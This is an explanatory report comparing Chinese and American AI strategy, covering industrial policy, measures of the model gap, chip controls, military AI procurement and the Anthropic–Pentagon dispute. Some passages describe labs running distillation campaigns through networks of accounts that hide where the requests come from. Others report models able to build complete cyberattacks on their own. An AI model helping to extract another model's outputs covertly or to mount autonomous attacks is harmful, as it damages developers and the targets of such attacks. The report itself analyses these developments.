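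The random assignment makes this the cleanest causal evidence of the four studies. It applies to AI only by analogy, because the experiment covered venture capital and private equity in general and measured preferences, not company performance. The result is compatible with what happened in the AI investments, since a fund manager may not want officials among the fund's own investors, yet take a city's stake in a robot maker as a sign that the company will get permits and customers. Both results suggest that coordination works better when Beijing sets the priorities and cities do the investing, as Liuzhou did. The drawback is that some of the best fund managers may turn the money down.

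### Demand, targets and waste

Beijing can tell ministries to promote AI, but that does not make AI profitable for factories. For example, servers sold with DeepSeek's models installed brought in few repeat orders. Supporters of coordination can reply that governments help determine what is profitable. Subsidies and large early orders let manufacturers expand and cut prices, after which a product may sell without help. Chen sees fierce competition emerging in humanoid robots, as it did in electric cars and solar panels. Several Chinese robot makers have each produced more than 1,000 units and won contracts with manufacturers such as BYD and CATL.

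This reply works for products that become cheaper as output grows. It is less convincing when the main cost of using AI is reorganising an office or retraining its staff, because larger orders do not reduce that cost. American companies have the same difficulty. Klaassen and McDonald cite an MIT report that found that 95% of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit or loss.

Officials and companies can also meet targets without achieving their purpose. A city can meet the loosely defined 70% target by counting whatever is easiest. Companies also learn to collect subsidies. Branstetter and colleagues draw on interviews with managers and consultants in three eastern cities, who described a growing reliance on brokers to find subsidy programmes and complete the paperwork, usually for a percentage of the money. Managers may not know what a programme was meant to achieve.

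One defence of vague targets is that they let cities adapt a national aim to local industry. Another is that officials who want a visible achievement sometimes produce a useful one. UBTECH's robots exist regardless of what Liuzhou's officials hoped to gain from them. But when a government rewards high adoption figures, those figures are weak evidence that its policy has worked.

Competition between local governments also leads to the duplication that Xi complained about, and to data centres with too few customers. Idle data centres waste a lot of money because their chips lose value as better ones appear. Many companies also fail. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. Beraja, Peng and colleagues counted about 1.4 million companies whose registrations mentioned AI or related terms.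 If both counts define an AI company in the same way, about 6% of them closed.

ChinaTalk considers these failures more likely to result from industrial policy than to signal a market correction. The state has concentrated on early-stage companies, many of which fail in any country. Chen thinks robotics could repeat the history of electric cars and solar panels, with rapid commercialisation and falling prices followed by overcapacity and trade disputes. Shipbuilding is a less favourable precedent, because research cited by Branstetter and colleagues found that Chinese subsidies greatly increased the industry's output and global market share but did little for long-term profits or innovation, and cost more than they were worth.

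Overcapacity can speed up deployment, because more factories can afford robots when a glut makes them cheap. It is therefore a stronger objection to the premise that the state can coordinate without wasting too much money than to the claim that coordination speeds deployment. The waste may slow deployment later, when money runs short. Scott Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, warns that local governments are short of cash and that China may not have enough venture capital. Local governments set up an average of 238 venture funds a year from 2013 to 2018, but governments have created only about 115 a year since 2019. Chen expects any correction to come as a political signal from the top, at a time outsiders will struggle to predict.

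### Jobs and the risk of a reversal

Fast deployment could provoke a backlash. In Singer's more worrying scenario, AI Plus succeeds and changes the job market faster than the government can respond. Youth unemployment in China reached 18.9% in August 2025 and was still 16.9% in March 2026, according to Lawfare, although weak private hiring and the property slump contributed. Beijing could also use the chain of command that speeds deployment to stop it, and has shown that it can withdraw AI at short notice. In 2025, technology companies had to turn off AI functions across the country during the four-day university entrance exam to prevent cheating.

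Chen argues that AI is more likely to disrupt administrative and junior professional work than to replace carpenters or electricians, so graduates could struggle to find office jobs even while the trades are short of workers. Chen therefore disagrees with the common argument that China's ageing population will need AI to replace retiring workers.

Another reply is that the government will notice problems and adjust. The AI Plus plan calls for assessing the risks to employment, and Lawfare cites field experiments in which governments responded to 36% of local queries in China and 22% in the United States. But Chen describes a weakness in this feedback. The leading AI cities rely on migrant workers who usually lack local household registration, which gives access to public services. City officials have no formal political responsibility for these workers, so they have less reason to act when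 AI takes their jobs. If the leadership doesn't hear complaints until they become unrest, it is more likely to respond abruptly.

### Which kinds of deployment the argument covers

Where China deploys AI faster, the reason may be its larger manufacturing sector and greater public trust in AI rather than state coordination. China has about 105 million manufacturing workers and the United States 13 million, according to Klaassen and McDonald, so China has many more places to use factory robots. MERICS likewise considers the size and variety of Chinese manufacturing an advantage in industrial robotics. In a 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

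The argument is most convincing where the state runs the site or is the main customer. A public owner can order the system, connect it to power and data, and accept a loss while staff learn to use it. Klaassen and McDonald count 18 fully automated port terminals in China, with another 27 under construction, and 260 hospitals that use DeepSeek. However, installing a model in a hospital does not ensure that doctors rely on it.

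The argument is also plausible for robots in private factories. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) report in *Embodied AI* that provinces are investing in local companies whose systems learn from workers in factories. Common standards matter for such machines, their cost should fall as output grows, and a city can introduce the robot maker to its first customers. So far the evidence is mainly of investment and production, with no proof yet that the robots make factories more productive.

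The argument does not extend easily to building the most advanced models. A commentary on interest.co.nz that stresses the Chinese state's power to organise industry still accepts that the United States may keep its lead if the main prize is AGI. Its case for China depends on AI's value coming from cheap deployment and industrial use.

Central coordination helps ordinary offices least. A law firm or an online shop can buy AI as a service over the internet, without waiting for a power line or a national standard. Its main difficulties are usually with its own staff, records and working methods, which a ministry cannot reorganise. Chen and Rithmire acknowledge that AI deployment in China remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, even though the targets are national.

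## The argument that innovation ecosystems sustain a lead

The main argument for the American approach starts from invention instead of deployment. Its supporters say the United States will keep producing the best models because it has the stronger *innovation ecosystem*, meaning the firms, investors, universities, skilled people and customers whose interaction produces new technology without a single director. Their reasoning has four steps:

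1. Nobody knows in advance which technical path will lead to the next advance.
2. Many independent, well-funded attempts will find it sooner than one plan would.
3. Success attracts money, talent and customers, which pay for the next advance.
4. Rivals cannot copy the result fast enough to erase the lead.

If all this is true, the country with the stronger ecosystem stays ahead at the frontier, even if China puts AI into factories sooner. The argument does not specify how long the lead has to be. A few months may be enough to win customers, but a rival a few months behind can still offer most of the same uses.

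### Betting on several paths

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a good example of a new approach that succeeded. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since o1-preview's release, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. Google took the top score with its own reasoning model in March 2025, and OpenAI regained it about two weeks later.

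One success does not prove that a central plan would have missed the idea, but competition has made the American lead less dependent on any single company. In Epoch AI's data to May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155.1 and 159.4, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but on these scores the United States would still have led with any one of these four companies alone.

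The American advantage has to come from how much money and computing power each attempt has, not from the number of attempts. By Jernite and colleagues' count, twice as many organisations have trained very large models in China as in the United States. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested another Moonshot model in November 2025 and saw growing depth in China's AI sector, with more companies reaching the Chinese frontier. So China has an innovation ecosystem too, and its labs learn from one another. If several attempts are better than one plan, that is a reason to expect China to do well too.

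The American attempts may also be less independent than they look. CSIS argues that the United States is increasingly committed to one pathway, which depends on advanced chips, enormous data centres and ever larger models. If that pathway stops producing gains, several companies could fail together.

Chinese labs have had to work harder on efficiency. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a House committee, describes some of their methods. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to each other, that needs less computation, and Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad) adopted it. Several labs also store their models' numbers less precisely, which makes the models smaller and cheaper to run. American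 companies work on efficiency too, but it is more central to Chinese research. A breakthrough that makes training cheaper might therefore come from China first.

### Money, computing power, customers and researchers

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, or about $160 billion each, according to Chan. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the American firms' average. The comparison leaves out other Chinese companies and the state, but Chinese government funds are unlikely to make up the difference. According to Beraja, Peng and colleagues, the funds invested $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, less than a third of what the four American firms planned to spend in one year.

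Caixin Global (2026) reported further figures from Stanford University's AI Index, which put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion and counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. Some of the private investment may pay for the same data centres as the $650 billion, so the two sums should not be added.

The difference in computing power appears in individual models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5. It estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as many to train GPT-5, and that Elon Musk's company xAI used 86 times as many to train Grok 4. It labels both American figures speculative.

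Kimi K2.5 nonetheless scored 148.2 on the ECI, slightly above Grok 4 (147.4) and slightly below GPT-5 (150.0). Moonshot released it in January 2026, five to six months after the two American models. Better methods were known by then, which probably explains some of the saving in computing power. These figures suggest that extra computing power does more to help a firm reach a given level of performance early than to keep its models permanently better.

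Customers pay for the next model, and their reactions can help train it. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by continually training their models on user feedback. A lab that publishes its weights gets less of this feedback, because many people run the model on their own machines. It also earns less. Chan says American companies make far more money directly from their models, since most of the best ones are available only to paying customers.

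The American advantage in people is harder to establish. Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Chan (2026) illustrates this with a chart by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, from an article on whether top Chinese researchers have stayed in the United States. A researcher from China may train in one country and work in the other, so a count by origin does not show which country benefits. China led in publications, with 41% of top papers, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global.

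Both governments also affect where researchers work. The United States restricts foreign students, and some DeepSeek employees have reportedly handed in their passports. Links between American companies and universities are weakening too. Chan says companies now share less of their most advanced research with academics, who lack the computing power to do comparable work.

### How to measure a lead in months

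Analysts usually measure a lead as the time between the release of the trailing side's best model and the release of the first rival model that did as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026.

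By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days. Neither model had changed, but 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight release. A gap measured this way grows by one day each day until the side that is behind releases something better, and then it drops. An estimate made just after a major Chinese release will therefore be smaller than one made just before it.

This method looks backwards. In a July article, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) also estimated a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The analyst put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI using the backward-looking method, but expected Chinese labs to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its April announcement. The forward-looking gap matters more for planning, but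 it is a forecast and assumes that past rates of progress continue.

Analysts can also convert a difference in scores into time. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, but Epoch AI reports a gap of four months, mainly because of how it treats uncertainty. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher, the gap would be six months.

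CAISI uses a method from educational testing, treating models as students and test tasks as exam questions. In its formula,

*probability of solving a task = σ(model's ability − task's difficulty)*

the function σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. On CAISI's scale, every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. It would solve about 93% of tasks at a level of difficulty where DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half.

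Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

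### Why the estimates differ

Two further estimates cover cybersecurity alone. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on individual skills and on long attacks against simulated company networks. Barry's estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index.

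| Source and date | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and leading American | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight and closed, in cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
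| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) and closed, in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed | 3 months |

Some of these estimates compare countries, and others compare open with closed models. The results are similar because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but the comparisons are not interchangeable. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in early December, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

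The choice of tests matters more. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, solving 74% of tasks compared with 81%. The gap was wider on PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

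Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, which may explain part of this pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI is an American government body, so it is not neutral, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores as a check.

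Even two general indexes can give different results for the same model. According to the analyst scaling01, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with more than four months on the ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The analyst regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better measure of general ability. Stanford found that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, which Caixin Global reported as near parity. This result is harder to interpret because a small difference in scores can still represent several months of work if progress on those tests is slow.

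None of these estimates fully accounts for unreleased models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. The public got Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about as capable, only in June. If the February version was already that good, measuring from Fable 5's release could miss about three and a half months of the American lead. Chinese labs may also have unreleased models, but there is clearer evidence of American companies holding theirs back.

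The record supports the claim that the United States has sustained a lead. By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months.

There is less evidence that success feeds on itself strongly enough to keep widening the lead. The average gap between open and closed models rose only slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity, which was between six and ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions, Lambert was surprised that closed labs' greater computing power had not widened their lead.

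Forecasts differ on whether the gap will close. Mozilla found that the length of tasks that open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Chinese models never catch up in the trends that scaling01 fitted to the ECI.

### How chip controls affect the comparison

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese lab may be behind because its ideas are worse, or because it has equally good ideas but fewer chips. The number of months it is behind does not distinguish between these explanations.

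Chan judges that the controls have slowed Chinese AI development in the near term by making large-scale computing harder to obtain, but does not estimate the delay in months. Chan attributes Chinese labs' continued progress to more efficient models, smuggled chips, data centres abroad and training on rivals' outputs.

China's own chipmakers have replaced part of the missing supply. Chan puts their share of the Chinese AI chip market at about 41% in 2025, while Chen's figure is nearly 50%. Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. Each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best, so China has gained less computing power than these totals suggest.

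Manufacturing is the main bottleneck. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. They have to use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which raises costs and leaves more chips defective. Huawei connects many chips into larger systems to compensate, but these use more electricity for the same work.

The shortage is difficult to convert into a number of months. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries begins in 2023, after the main controls took effect, so it has no earlier baseline. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 11 times as much computing power for GPT-5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5. This gives a rough idea of the difference in resources, but the controls did not cause all of it. Chan also blames a lack of capital, and a start-up that cannot afford more chips would not benefit much from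 permission to buy them.

Amazon can buy the best chips and has one of the largest budgets in the industry, yet its Ergo model trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro. This shows that access to chips does not guarantee a place near the frontier, though a single model is weak evidence and Amazon may have had other priorities.

Because of the controls, the gap probably overstates how much better the American system is at developing models. Supporters of the ecosystem argument can reply that Washington's power to impose the controls comes partly from American companies' lead in chip design, which the ecosystem produced. But the controls also depend on foreign companies such as ASML and Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. The advantage may not last, since Chan expects the controls to speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

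### Copying through open weights and model outputs

Open weights now expose Chinese labs to copying more than they expose American labs, because American labs keep most of their best models closed. For example, an American company can build on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Moonshot cannot download the weights of Claude Fable 5.2.

Even when a model is closed, competitors can learn a lot from its answers. In *distillation*, a lab puts large numbers of questions to a stronger model and uses the answers to train its own. Chan told the House committee that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented large distillation campaigns, and Anthropic attributed some of them to Chinese labs including DeepSeek. Some campaigns used networks of accounts to hide where the requests came from.

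Chan does not think distillation explains all of China's progress, because it can improve a model only so much and Chinese labs publish research that American researchers recognise as original. scaling01 found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. The analyst gave several possible reasons, including that Chinese labs used distillation, that followers already know which direction works, and that Chinese labs trained specifically for well-known tests.

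Cybersecurity tests show how unevenly Chinese models can catch up. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the weakness. A model trained on another model's answers may do well on similar questions without gaining the skills needed for harder ones.

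That weakness did not protect the American lead for long. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model with that ability. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published the analysis, but Barry's estimate of six to seven months is similar.

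Followers can also undercut the leader on price. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far. Customers who do not need the best model can choose a cheaper one, leaving the leader with less revenue to fund its next advance. Lambert expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automation work (Interconnects). He also finds closed models more robust and more useful in general than open ones with similar scores, so the leading labs may keep their more demanding customers.

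Rivals match individual American models within months, so the claim that they cannot copy fast enough needs to be more precise. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis's scale, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months old. But OpenAI had already released its first reasoning models by then. The United States has stayed ahead by replacing its best models before rivals catch up with them, which requires continued spending.

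The value of a few months' lead depends on how quickly AI improves. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles about every four months, so a lab four months ahead could automate tasks twice as long, though a company that only wants a customer service chatbot may not notice the difference. If AI also speeds up the development of its successors, the same lead could become more valuable over time.

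### Public money and the risk of a bubble

The American ecosystem grew with help from the state. The Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and the government still supports academic research and computing. This history is a good objection to the claim that private markets alone sustain a lead, but a weaker one to the ecosystem argument, which depends on independent teams choosing what to try, even if some of their money is public. A government can fund many university laboratories without deciding which method should win.

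Public money may be necessary for ideas that companies neglect. Chan argues that American companies tend to focus on improvements that bring quick returns, and recommends giving university researchers large-scale computing power for longer-term work. If so, cutting public research could weaken the ecosystem even while private investment is at a record high.

A financial crash could do more immediate damage. CSIS warns that investors may have overvalued American AI companies and a sharp fall in their value could spread through the economy. It calculates that without spending on information-processing equipment and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025.

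Supporters can reply that an ecosystem tolerates failures well. When a company closes, others can hire its researchers and buy its data centres cheaply. This argument is weaker when many companies fail at once, and idle chips soon lose value. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have other profitable businesses to support them, while labs such as OpenAI depend more on investors.

China would not necessarily benefit from a stock market crash in New York. Its subsidies encourage many firms to enter the same industry, which lowers profits and makes it harder for each firm to raise money. Total profits in the electric-car industry fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024, according to CSIS. In January 2026 Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla. Chinese companies also rely on American investors, and 286 Chinese companies are listed on American stock exchanges,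 so a crash would hurt them too.

But Chinese labs have learned to work with less money and computing power. An American lab that has planned for ever larger data centres would have to make the same adjustment suddenly, while cheap open-weight models competed for its remaining customers.

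## Military AI: Pentagon acceleration and Chinese military-civil fusion

A lead in frontier AI helps a country's armed forces only if they can buy the best models, approve them for classified networks and train people to use them. The Pentagon relies on a few private labs for its most advanced models, and those labs may have their own views about military uses. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, buys AI from state-owned defence groups, universities and hundreds of newer companies.

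### How Claude reached American forces

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the US government's classified networks, according to Vincent (2026) in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. Anthropic and the Pentagon later went to court over a dispute, and the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describe the steps Claude went through to get onto those networks.

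Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, with the contractors Palantir and Amazon Web Services as partners. A Pentagon security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In June 2025 officials approved Claude for sensitive but unclassified information. A month later the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into more of the department's work.

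The military then used Claude in the war with Iran in early 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command ran Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helped generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Agencies were using Claude through other suppliers months before the Pentagon's main contract with Anthropic. This route can be quick, but the vetting took 18 months, which is longer than most models stay at the frontier.

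### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy intended to shorten this process. It was meant to turn the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, into an "AI-first" force, beginning with seven "pace-setting projects" (Department of War, 2026).

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
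| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Better and faster simulations of combat |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterring enemies by changing the pressure on them instead of relying on fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial models for three million military and civilian staff |
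| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for administrative work |

Each project had a single leader, who was required to report progress monthly and arrange a first demonstration within six months. Hegseth also gave every military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the first seven. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* presents this forced copying as the way to turn a few pilots into wider adoption.

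The strategy changes several steps in how the Pentagon acquires and deploys AI. Suppliers must be able to deliver new models within 30 days of public release, a primary criterion for selection. Officials had 180 days to start adding a clause permitting "any lawful use" to AI contracts. An office that refuses to share data with the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.

For testing and approval, Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wanted offices to accept each other's security approvals instead of repeating them. The defence authorisation act for 2026 contains binding requirements, as Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, and the board cannot waive them because they are statutory.

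Hegseth favoured competition between small teams over central planning, consistent with the execution-led approach. But he pursued it through central priorities, compulsory follow-on projects and a ranking by speed and impact. This resembles how Beijing's targets reach Chinese provinces, except that a defence secretary can give the organisations involved direct orders.

### What the Pentagon had delivered by late 2026

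Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August. GenAI.mil is a partial exception because officials have published its user numbers. It had almost 1.7 million users by July, more than half of the intended total (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). A team set up to promote the platform has worked with units such as the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*).

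GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said other models would soon follow. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The gap shows how long adding a supplier can take, though it does not directly test the 30-day rule, which concerns how quickly suppliers' newest models reach the force. The approved versions handle sensitive unclassified information, whereas Hegseth wanted models available at every level of classification. The Pentagon moved faster on secret systems. On 1 May it increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

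User numbers are also a poor measure of how much work the models do. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official could not build AI agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to email. Access may vary, since the platform's task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July.

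Results also differ by task. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said that automatic target recognition had "really earned its place" but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*). The Iran campaign is the most dramatic example of the military using AI, but weak evidence for the strategy, because the military already had both Maven and Claude before January 2026.

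Hegseth continued his reorganisation in October by proposing an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later the Pentagon was still setting deadlines to work out the command's form (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Military-civil fusion

*Military-civil fusion* is China's policy of moving technology and suppliers between the civilian economy and the armed forces. The fullest public evidence on its role in AI comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a Georgetown University CSET study of the PLA's published contracts.

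Military-civil fusion has its origins in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned military companies to make civilian products, partly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced the policy itself in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy. Xi wants closer integration in both directions, including easier access to military contracts for civilian companies and universities. Beijing now uses the term less in public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in its aims for the defence sector.

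The PLA publishes notices naming the winners of its public tenders. A supplier that performs well may then gain access to unpublished contracts, some of which are awarded without competition. Shanghai Jiao Tong University signed 14 public contracts for military AI in 2023 and 2024, according to an article on Magzter, a digital newsstand. One was for a maritime "kill web", which links sensors and weapons at sea. Others were for tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones.

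Much less is public about what happens after an award. The PLA buys testing technology, including for a project to check how well sensors perform on its Rainbow-4 drone. But the notices do not include what standard an AI system has to meet, who approves it or how troops use it.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues searched PLA award notices from January 2023 to December 2024 for keywords, then used language models to help pick out those related to AI. They counted a notice if the contract supported the development or deployment of AI or autonomous technology, which includes logistics and virtual reality as well as drones. They found 2,857 notices. They also used language models to extract the winners, bids and prices, and checked a sample by hand.

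In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations. Of these, 243 (72%) were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership.

Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions. Contracts won by state-owned enterprises were larger, averaging about $747,000 in known value compared with $170,000 for nontraditional vendors. They were also worth more in total, at $242.9 million compared with $100.8 million. China Electronics Technology Group led the state-owned enterprises with 90 contracts, and the speech-technology company iFlytek Digital led the nontraditional vendors with 20.

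Some private suppliers sell the PLA weapons as well as software. Tengden's armed TB-001 drone is one of the first complete weapon systems that a privately owned company is known to have sold to the PLA, according to Defense One (2025).

Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts for which the study recorded their bids, and state-owned enterprises won 63% of theirs. This suggests real competition, but each notice lists only the three best bids, so the true success rates are lower and the gap between the two groups may be larger. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the change. Private companies might have entered the market anyway as AI became more useful to the PLA.

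The number of notices published from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of about 20% (the study gives 16%). The comparison starts in May because the researchers lacked some notices from the first four months of 2023. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, identified 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, but it used different records and a different definition.

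The largest omission from the published notices is secret work. The 2,090 notices that include a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, whereas Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon alone was worth up to $200 million. China's annual military spending is several hundred billion dollars, so the notices probably cover only a small part of what the PLA spends on AI. The most sensitive systems are the least likely to appear, and they may come disproportionately from state-owned companies. The "nontraditional" category is also uncertain, because some of the companies in it almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

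### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude before the model joined GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", arguing that a supplier should not be able to veto military decisions.

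On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, a national security designation the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. He said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, treating Anthropic as essential and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Government lawyers later said in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*).

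Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found the wider penalties unlawful.

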